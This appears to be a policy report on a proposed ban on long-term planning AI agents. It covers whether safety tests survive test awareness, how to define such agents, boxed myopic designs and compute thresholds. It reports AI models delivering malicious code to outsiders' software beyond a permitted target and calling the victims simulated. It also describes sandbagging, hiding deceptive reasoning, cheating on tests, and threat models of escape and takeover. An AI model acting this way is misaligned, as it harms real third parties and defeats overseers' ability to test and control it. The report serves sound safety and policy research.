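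In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's attempt to explain the July attack. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its code and simulated everything from there. They edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

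They also questioned the model directly at the same point. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The gap between answers and actions was less clear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, the result counts against any safety test that consists of asking a model which actions would be wrong.

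Mythos 5 often defended its attack by stating that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Its evidence for this was poor. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. They ran eight models through the exercises, between 200 and 500 times each, without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each exercise had a permitted target, and they tested whether the model would attack somebody else's software to reach it.

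| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
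| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, and a more skilled model that reasoned the same way might go ahead. The score does not reflect this risk, so it makes GPT-5.5 look as safe as Opus 5.5.

The good scores of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a check that a model behaves as its makers intend) in only 2% of its runs. The newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models have become better behaved or better at detecting tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

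Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody real would suffer. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) accept this as a partial explanation but still find the behaviour worrying. The model sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it once declared a 64-character string fake because it miscounted the characters as 63. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the victims existed.

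Cohen's dilemma covers only an agent that behaves well because it thinks someone is judging it. An agent may also behave badly because it thinks it is in a harmless game, which makes its failures ambiguous too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence anyway, because the "simulated" people in July were real.

These results support Cohen's premise that tests are less reliable when models recognize them, but they do not show that any model passed a test in order to escape later. GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample, because it usually recognized the simulation and often failed anyway.

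### From before deployment to before development

If passing a safety test is not reliable evidence that an agent is safe, a rule that licenses agents for passing will sometimes license a dangerous one. Stricter testing would not solve this, so the proposals call for a decision before anyone builds the agent.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that wanted LTPAs banned "until proven safe", has also argued more broadly for regulating AI before it is developed. In CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků observes that the first wave of AI policy, including the EU's AI Act and an American executive order, concentrated on checking models before release. He calls such checks necessary but insufficient. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch. Further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Agents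 that go on learning after release may come to behave differently from the version that passed. And someone could still steal or leak a model that fails its tests.

Most of these points show that testers miss things, and a regulator could respond by testing again after release. But the last point applies even if the tests work perfectly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a related danger: a powerful misaligned model could escape control while its developer was still training it or using it internally, in which case a licence that depends on the finished model's test results would come too late.

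However, a regulator that acts before training must refuse whole categories of system based only on a design and a plan, whereas examining a finished agent would give it at least some evidence about that agent.

The Institute for Security and Technology draws the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. It argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control, and wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, and renew their authorization repeatedly. This would produce far more evidence than a prohibition, but it depends on people surviving the first serious failure and learning from it. That is a reasonable assumption for today's models but not for an agent able to escape control permanently. Schemes that build up evidence from shorter sequences of actions depend on a similar assumption.

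### What tests can still establish

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability even if it cannot prove that the model has good intentions. For example, a model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can do so, whatever its motives. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accept this, although they are pessimistic about testing in general. Regulators could therefore wait to impose a prohibition until a test reveals a dangerous ability.

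The weakness of this plan is that a test shows only the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. In a 2026 post, AISI likewise reported that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability. In both cases, testers could have underestimated a model that was doing its best. The underestimate would be larger if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

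As *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes, developers had nonetheless relied mainly on the argument that current systems were not capable of causing a catastrophe. Google DeepMind later tried to make a careful argument of this kind for scheming, but external reviewers found it inadequate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind's eleven tests of a model's awareness of its own situation amounted to about three distinct ones. The reviewers also thought the reasoning was circular, because the test results are trustworthy only if the model could not sandbag (deliberately underperform), and that inability is part of what DeepMind was trying to show.

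So a failed test is better evidence for prohibiting an agent than a passed test is for allowing it. Tests are still more useful than Cohen's dilemma might suggest, since people learned a good deal about Mythos 5 from the July incident and the study that followed. But a regulator who acted only after a failed test would be relying on dangerous agents to fail their tests.

### Evidence from inside the model

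Another reply is that testers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, explains that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has learned to be safe or to recognize a test, though internal activity might. Li and colleagues describe several studies in which researchers located a signal of test awareness inside a model, and others in which changing such signals changed the model's behaviour. In principle, a tester could suppress these signals and observe what the model does when it treats the situation as real.

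This is probably the most promising answer to the dilemma, because it doesn't require a perfect illusion. But it is still a kind of test, and Kovařík and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might know about such methods and make them less informative. They think this may be harder than behaving deceptively on an ordinary benchmark.

A model's written reasoning also deserves more trust if its training record shows that its developers never rewarded it for hiding that reasoning. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far one of these mistakes had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In an experiment with such training, cited by Kovařík and colleagues, OpenAI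 penalized a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs while continuing to misbehave.

### What would end the prohibition

Cohen wants the ban to last only until people can verify that an advanced long-term planner would be safe. Critics can fairly object that this may never happen, which would make the ban permanent. If success on weaker agents is no evidence about stronger ones, people could validate a verification method only on the stronger agents, which the law forbids them to build.

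Cohen's claim about track records concerns methods that work by tricking the agent, which stop working once the agent notices. The claim need not apply to every kind of evidence, and the objection is weaker if it does not. A proof about an agent's design would not fail in this way, provided that developers could check the trained network against it. Neither would a method for reading a model's goals, if it still worked on models that knew about it and had learned to resist it.

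Researchers can begin testing the second kind of method on weak models by training some of them to deceive and asking another team to identify them. AISI announced a similar trial in December 2025, an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Success would not prove that a method works on far more capable agents, but it would be better evidence than a long run of passed tests, because the method would have been tried against models trained to deceive.

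How much of this evidence should be enough is partly a political choice. In September 2024, MIRI proposed one way to structure that choice, in which regulation would require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For a long-term planner, these would include the assumption that the agent cannot recognize the test, or that recognizing it would not change its behavior. A legislature could then lift the prohibition for each design whose developer justified every assumption.

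The assumption about recognition would currently be among the hardest to defend. Kovařík and colleagues think it is far from settled that tests must eventually stop working, and they want more research before anyone concludes that they will. Cohen thinks the failure is predictable and wants the prohibition in place during that research.

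## Which systems count as long-term planning agents

To obey a ban on long-term planning agents, a developer needs to know before training a system whether it would count as one. Cohen told British MPs that such agents were much easier to define than AI, and he and his co-authors later defined them in one sentence. The definition is clear for some familiar systems, but whether it covers the agents that companies now train to do long pieces of work depends on what "long" means.

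### Reading the definition

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm "designed to produce plans", and it must favour one plan over another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Jakub Kraus, who hosts the Center for AI Policy's podcast, read this definition to Cohen in September 2024.

Suppose an electricity company uses a program to decide where to build power stations. The program drafts thousands of building schedules, estimates what each would cost over 30 years, and recommends the cheapest. It meets every part of the definition, although it isn't the kind of system people fear.

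Each part of the definition excludes some systems. A travel website that lists ten routes in alphabetical order produces plans but doesn't prefer any of them. A thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 degrees serves a goal but doesn't forecast which plan would work better. Software that keeps a video call sharp may forecast network conditions, but only a second or so ahead.

The definition allows any goal, not just reward. It also doesn't require the system to carry out its plans, so the power-station program counts even though it only prints a recommendation. The definition doesn't require a level of capability either. The 2024 proposal makes "dangerously capable" a separate condition, so the electricity company could keep its program, which is an LTPA but not a dangerously capable one. Osogami combines the two conditions when he describes LTPAs as planning over long periods "far more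 effectively than humans". Under that description, the power-station program would be too weak to be an LTPA.

Cohen has also described the risky class more narrowly. His biography at LawZero, a research nonprofit that Bengio founded, refers to advanced algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term" using a world model they have learned, and he told the MPs much the same. The 2024 definition leaves out both "explicitly" and the learned model. The learned model matters because the argument about reward seizure concerns an agent that works out for itself where its reward comes from. The power-station program contains only what its programmers typed in, such as fuel prices and demand. It has no information about its own computer or the people who could switch it off, so it cannot make plans involving them. The older wording would have excluded this program without a separate test of capability.

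### A rival definition

CFG, the think tank that asked governments to ban LTPAs "until proven safe", defined them differently, as systems that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies based on rewards that people assign and on "self-generated internal goals that are not transparent to their human creators". This definition is based on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. It also requires the system to act on its plans and to have formed goals of its own that its makers can't read. It doesn't mention a long horizon, although the name LTPA does.

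The power-station program is an LTPA under Cohen's definition but not under this one, because its makers wrote its goal themselves.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. For example, the makers of a customer-service assistant might train it on people's ratings of single replies, and users might then discover that it can run a month-long sales campaign in which it keeps steering customers towards something nobody asked for. The assistant would be an LTPA under CFG, but under Cohen's definition its makers could argue that it isn't one because they designed it to reply to messages.

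A regulator would struggle to apply CFG's definition. CFG says that current tests cannot clearly document or predict the hidden goals, so neither a regulator nor a developer could establish whether a system has them. CFG would also allow LTPAs once developers can build transparent ones, but a system with transparent goals would no longer meet its definition. This inconsistency is minor in a summit recommendation, but a statute would have to correct it.

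A more serious problem is that the definition might miss the agent Cohen worries about most. An agent that wants exactly the reward its makers assigned has neither invented nor hidden its goal, but according to the 2022 argument, it would still seize control. Supporters could reply that the agent's theory of where its reward comes from amounts to a goal of its own, but that is a generous reading, and the definition covers the agent only if one accepts it.

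### Six systems

Cohen has commented on chatbots and on systems that imitate people, but neither he nor CFG worked through a list of cases. The answers in this section follow from the wording of the two definitions.

| System | LTPA under the 2024 definition? | LTPA under CFG's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, if a whole game is "long" | No, its makers chose its goal |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | No |
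| Chatbot tuned with human feedback | Probably not | Yes, if it can carry out complex strategies and has hidden goals |
| Coding agent trained by reinforcement on day-long tasks | Yes, if a day is "long" | Yes, if it has hidden goals |
| Predictor in a loop that carries out each predicted action | Probably not | Probably not |
| Predictor in a loop that picks the best of many plans | Yes, if it looks far enough ahead | No, if the user wrote the goal |

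The definition might well include a chess engine, which is harmless because its goal concerns nothing beyond the board. The engine produces sequences of moves and ranks them by how likely they are to win. It may look ahead to the end of the game, which could be 60 moves away. Those moves take minutes in a fast game and months in a game played by post, so the same program could have a short or a long horizon depending on the pace of the game.

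A language model trained only to predict text ranks words by how likely they are to come next. It can write a business plan, but it picks words based on what a person might write, regardless of whether the plan would succeed.

Developers turn such a model into a chatbot partly by training it on human ratings. Cohen counts the result as a weak reinforcement learner, but the definition of an LTPA also requires a long horizon. If people rate one reply at a time, training favours whatever makes that reply look good, and later events don't affect the rating. A chatbot would have a long horizon if its developers rewarded it for keeping a customer subscribed for a year.

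The coding agent matters most because companies are building systems like it. Suppose its developers give it a large program to repair, let it take thousands of actions over a day, and score it on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. Training then favours early actions that help hours later, such as reading the documentation before changing anything. Cohen calls reinforcement learners with long horizons the central example of LTPAs because developers optimize them "for competence at long-term goals", so he evidently doesn't require an agent to draw up a list of plans to compare. A developer could object that the coding agent never draws up such a list, but on Cohen's reading it still meets every part of the definition except perhaps "long".

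A predictor can also become part of an agent without further training. Osogami describes two arrangements. In one, the language model controls the agent. A program prompts it for the next action, carries that action out, reports the result, and repeats the process. If the model only predicts what a skilled person would do, the system still imitates that person. In the other arrangement, a separate controller breaks up the task and searches for a good plan, using the model for individual steps. The controller might simply sample many candidates from the model and keep the best.

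That search produces an LTPA out of parts that are not LTPAs, and how far it departs from imitation depends on how much it searches. If the controller picks the best of 100 complete plans, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the predictor alone, because it must appear among the 100 to be picked. A disastrous plan that the predictor would write once in a billion attempts would then be chosen at most once in ten million. But if the controller builds the plan in 20 steps and picks the best of ten suggestions at each, the limit rises to 10^20, which is too high to protect against such a plan.

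A regulator would have to classify the predictor together with the program that controls it. A customer who writes a short controlling program may have built a long-term planning agent (LTPA), even if the company that trained the predictor never did.

### Task length and planning horizon

The best-known measurements of how long a task agents can now complete come from METR, which reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is different from the planning horizon in the definition of an LTPA, despite the similar name.

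METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For a GPT-5 agent, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

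Newer models can do much longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the length of task Claude Opus 4.5 can do at about five hours, and the length for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

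The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between individual people, could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also found in June 2026 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests.

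Agents also do worse at ordinary work than at METR's tasks, most of which can be scored automatically. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate real-world horizons at a success rate of 80%. Naam's figures were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI nevertheless says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

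The coding agent trained on day-long tasks is therefore a realistic example. But a regulator cannot use METR's figures to determine whether its planning horizon is long, because they measure how difficult a task is, in human working time. METR says they do not show how long an agent can act on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent might complete a week's work in a day, and if its training never rewarded anything that happened after that day, its planning horizon might be only a day. The power-station program plans 30 years ahead but could not complete any of METR's tasks, so a regulator who used METR's figure as the planning horizon would misjudge both systems.

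The two quantities are still related. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train agents on longer tasks have to reward actions whose benefits arrive later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, so the horizons that companies train over have probably grown too. This evidence is indirect, because a model might also improve at long tasks by imitating people who are good at them.

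A regulator could look instead at the settings a developer chose. In reinforcement learning, the developer may divide the agent's experience into episodes and count only the reward within each one. Developers also commonly use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The weights of all future steps add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100, so researchers often describe the agent as having a horizon of about 100 steps. A factor of 0.9999 gives a horizon of about 10,000 steps.

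An agent that acts once a second would take less than three hours to complete those 10,000 steps, while one that acts once a day would take 27 years. A legislature would have to decide whether "long" refers to steps or to calendar time. The number of steps probably better indicates how elaborate a scheme an agent could carry out, but calendar time also matters because it determines how long people have to notice the scheme.

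Neither setting guarantees what the trained agent will pursue. Another agent could learn to pursue outcomes after its episode ends, just as the agent in the coin experiment learned to run to the end of the level. However, an inspector can read the settings before training starts.

### Why Cohen would spare imitators

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the law could "give a pass" to systems that are basically pure imitations of people. He thinks such a system will not use its abilities for radically superhuman activities, however good it becomes at imitation.

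Kraus objected that a model might need to know more about 1946 than any person does to predict the next word of a news article from that year, and that there seems to be no upper limit to how useful such knowledge could be. Cohen agreed, but he distinguished the ability inside the system from the ability its behaviour displays. When a person writes an essay without much thought, an imitator might do "crazy calculations" to predict the words slightly better, but the essay it produces is still about as good as the person's.

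He also agreed that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective and unlock that ability. The exemption therefore has to depend on what developers do later as well as what they built at the start. A law that permanently exempted any model that began as an imitator would exempt most of today's chatbots and coding agents.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a more formal kind of safety. It deliberately underestimates how likely its human demonstrator is to take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If the demonstrator would turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, the imitator might turn left 55% of the time, turn right 35%, and ask for help the remaining 10%. It asks less often as it learns. As long as its estimates really are too low, it never takes an action more often than the demonstrator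 would, so it can't make a disaster likely if that disaster would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

Imitation limits how useful a system can be for the same reason that it makes the system safer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, observed that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as what it imitates. An imitator could still beat people by acting faster and more consistently, but the agenda described imitation as unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run. Imitation also needs demonstrations from experts, whereas people can often judge whether a task was done well even if they could not do it themselves.

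One possible way around the limit is to ask a model to predict people who are not in its training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a predictor might describe what more capable people would do if they existed, and so produce work that no known person could. The output would still have to be something a conceivable human might write. It is unclear whether Cohen's exemption would cover such a predictor, because the people it imitates do not exist and nobody can check how accurate the imitation is.

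Cohen also expects a large group of imitators to behave like an organization of humans, which he considers "great". He should be more concerned about this, because organizations of humans have seized power before, and a million fast copies of one person could do things that the person could not. His argument is more convincing for a single imitator, or for a group whose members imitate different and reasonably trustworthy people.

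### Why a boxed myopic agent has nothing to gain

Cohen has also designed a reinforcement learner that he thinks people could safely build. The agent is myopic, meaning it optimizes only for reward within a bounded episode, and it runs in a sealed room. He described it to Kraus as "Boxed Myopic AI".

A person goes into the room and works with the agent. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode. The door opens only after the episode has ended, and the person can then tell everyone what they learned. The agent may fully understand how its advice will affect the world, but none of those effects can change the reward it receives during the episode.

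Suppose the agent considers persuading its visitor to hire hackers to break in and fix its reward at the maximum. The visitor cannot contact anyone without opening the door, and by then the episode is over. The agent's objective includes only reward from that episode, so the hackers would arrive too late to increase it. Being more intelligent wouldn't help the agent, because the plan brings no reward even if it is certain to succeed.

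The design requires both isolation and an objective limited to the current episode. An agent with month-long episodes and an internet connection could take control in the first week and receive maximum reward for the other three. An agent in a sealed room whose objective covered the following decade would have a strong incentive to recruit its visitor. The coding agent with day-long tasks may have episodes, but it would not qualify because it usually works on computers connected to other people's systems.

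The agent can still tamper with its reward inside the room. If the visitor types in the scores, the agent may try to deceive or threaten the visitor into typing high ones. It also has no incentive to avoid giving advice that does harm outside, as long as the advice sounds good in the room. Cohen's design removes the incentive to take over the world, but people would still have to check the agent's work before using it.

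The design depends on an airtight room and on training that produces an agent with no interest in anything after the episode. The second condition is harder to verify because developers cannot verify the goals of trained agents. Anthropic's accidental internet connections in 2026 suggest that developers could also fail to seal the room.

Cohen said that people could build a boxed agent, though he wasn't sure it would be simple. He accepted that it could not deal with the economy at high frequency. It could help an engineer design a turbine, but it couldn't answer customers' emails or repair running software. Kraus expected businesses to avoid such constraints unless someone imposed them. A law that banned unconstrained agents and allowed boxed ones would give companies a reason to accept the inconvenience.

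However, the definition of an LTPA does not depend on whether the agent is confined to a room. A boxed agent with afternoon-long episodes would fall outside the ban because its horizon is short. If its visitor stayed for a year, its horizon would be long and it might count as an LTPA, even though the room would protect the outside world in the same way. In the interview, Cohen explicitly exempted only imitators, so a law that followed his reasoning would need to add an exemption for boxed agents.

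### What the definition misses and what it catches

The word "designed" lets companies argue that they designed a helpful assistant and that the planning was incidental. In response, a court could look at what the developers rewarded and over how many steps, and ignore how they describe the product. Cohen suggested something similar to the MPs in 2023, when he said the rules should apply to the algorithm that produces a model. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to measure a system's agency directly and set a legal maximum.

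Examining how a system was trained would still miss some planners. Osogami describes agents that work out a plan slowly and then retrain a faster part of themselves to do similar tasks without planning. A company could do something similar with two systems by training a new model to imitate the recorded actions of a long-horizon planner. The new model's training would contain no reward and no horizon, yet the model might behave much like the planner. The exemption for imitators therefore has to specify that they imitate people who did the work themselves. This is becoming difficult to guarantee as more of the text and code in training data comes from AI.

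Replacing "designed to" with "capable of", as CFG does, would close these gaps. But a developer cannot be sure what a system will be capable of until it exists, and the 2024 proposal is meant to stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them. Design is probably the better basis for a rule that applies before training, if the law defines design by the training method and covers any program later built around the model.

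Cohen accepts that harmless systems would also be caught. When Kraus asked him about this, he said there would "absolutely" be false positives. These would be strong planners that would not have seized control. Weak planners, such as the power-station program, are exempt under the condition about dangerous capability.

Cohen's own pessimistic agent plans towards a goal and refers some decisions to a human mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) presents the possibility of significantly outperforming some mentors as the agent's main advantage over an imitator, though the argument for this is informal except in a toy case. A sufficiently capable version would probably count as a long-term planning agent, and the ban would stop it until people could verify that it was safe. Cohen told Kraus that "we can't afford to wait until we are able to" draw the boundary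 tightly.

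## How much capability is too much

An electricity company's planning program can meet the definition of a long-term planning agent, but few people would consider it dangerous. The 2024 proposal would therefore ban such agents only if they are also "dangerously capable", and regulators would have to identify these before anyone trains them.

### From a list of abilities to a number

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators would list the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate the resources and the kind of training needed to produce an agent with those abilities, and the law would forbid anyone to train a long-term planning agent with that level of resources.

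He did not give a list in the interview, but his evidence to MPs suggests two entries: an AI hiding its intentions while people can still shut it down, and an AI copying itself to a machine that nobody knows about. Breaking into well-defended networks would be an obvious addition.

The standard concerns only what an agent might be able to do. Suppose a company wants to train a planner with five times the resources that experts think would make escape possible. The company could not get permission by pointing out that its last planner, trained with almost as many resources, never broke into anything. It would have to give the experts a reason to raise their estimate. This requirement follows from Cohen's distrust of tests.

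Cohen said the ban should apply when regulators "can't rule out the possibility" of escape, but strictly speaking they can rule out very little. A panel of experts might estimate the chance that a planner could escape at 1 in 1,000 for one level of resources, 1 in 50 for ten times that level, and 1 in 5 for a hundred times. Any of the three levels could serve as the legal limit, depending on how much risk people will accept. Cohen named no acceptable probability, so a legislature would have to choose one.

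Cohen named no firm level of resources either. When Kraus asked whether he had FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications) in mind, Cohen called that measure rough and crude but possible. He said regulators might be confident that nothing trained with less than "10 to the 20 something" operations was a real risk, or "maybe 10 to the 30 something". Taken literally, those figures span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. According to Osogami, the *Science* article doesn't specify how much is enough either, although training compute is the only specific criterion it suggests.

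The Centre for Future Generations named a threshold of 10^25 operations for high-risk models in general, but not for its proposed ban on long-term planning agents (LTPAs). It built on existing rules. The EU's AI Act used 10^25, and an American executive order, since repealed, used 10^26. Osogami calls both thresholds arbitrary.

The right level also depends on the world the agent would be in. Cohen told Kraus that people might build a world in which escaping takes more intelligence, or might "sleepwalk" into one where systems barely smarter than people can manage it. The level of capability that counts as dangerous would rise if power stations had better security and fall if agents were given the passwords to them. Regulators would therefore need to revise their estimate as such conditions changed, even if AI research made no progress.

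### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers it chooses in advance. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the network learns from. The training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

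Osogami applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the European threshold and is a little over a third of the American one.

An inspector could check such a figure against the hardware. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second but run at 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so a training run the size of Llama's would take about 53 days. If the developer declared a much smaller run but booked the chips for a year, the inspector would have reason to ask for an explanation.

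The formula covers a network that learns from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates long attempts at each task before learning from them, and a proper count has to include the computation this takes.

The count of training operations also has to be cumulative, as it is in the AI Act. Cohen would exempt models that only imitate people, so a company could legally train one with 10^27 operations and then use another 10^24 to turn it into a planner. If the company reported only the second figure, it would understate the planner's training compute by a factor of about a thousand.

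### How a fixed limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, an average of about 1.7-fold a year.

More recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, the developers had used the same methods and varied the amount of compute, so the researchers could see how much capability compute buys by itself. In their equation, a model's capability is

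*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The three families gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much. In other words, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

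At that rate, roughly a sixfold drop each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A legal limit fixed at 10^26 would then allow developers to use up to about 36 times the computation needed to reach the capability it was meant to prevent.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because estimates of *k* differ across the three Llama families. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their time rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold.

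| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years, if 10^26 is needed now | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^22 |

Even the slowest rate in the table would leave a fixed limit four times too high within two years.

A fixed limit on compute slows progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 points of capability a year even if nobody used more compute. At that rate, the best permitted systems could improve by 0.56 points, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on their scale, roughly every two years.

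A limit on training compute can block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. A limit set between the two amounts would have blocked only GPT-4.5.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. A ban on long-term planning agents (LTPAs) trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even if all of them counted as LTPAs. Each of the allowed models used less than three times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

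In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on measuring compute. The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not simply left out an expensive part of the training.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, was less alarmed. He pointed out that the disclosure covered only most of the models and guessed that the strongest ones, such as Claude Fable 5, had used more than 10^26. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and the newest methods need a third as much, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. On those guesses, a limit of 10^26 would have covered Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it but would barely cover an equally capable successor.

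Nesov is an outsider, and his earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, also 3 × 10^26, now looks several times too high. If even careful outsiders are this far off, regulators could not set a sensible limit from public information.

The disclosure shows that the 10^26 limit, which sounded very high in 2023, no longer separates the leading models from the rest. It does not show that the limit would have let a dangerous system through. Most of the exempted models may be unable to escape human control, in which case the ban was never meant to stop them.

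### Computation after training

A trained model can also do better by using more computation while working on a task. This inference compute is not included in the count of training operations. For example, a controller that samples 10,000 plans and keeps the best uses far more computation than one that samples ten, even though the underlying model is the same.

An obvious repair is to limit inference compute too. Osogami gives four reasons why that would not be enough.

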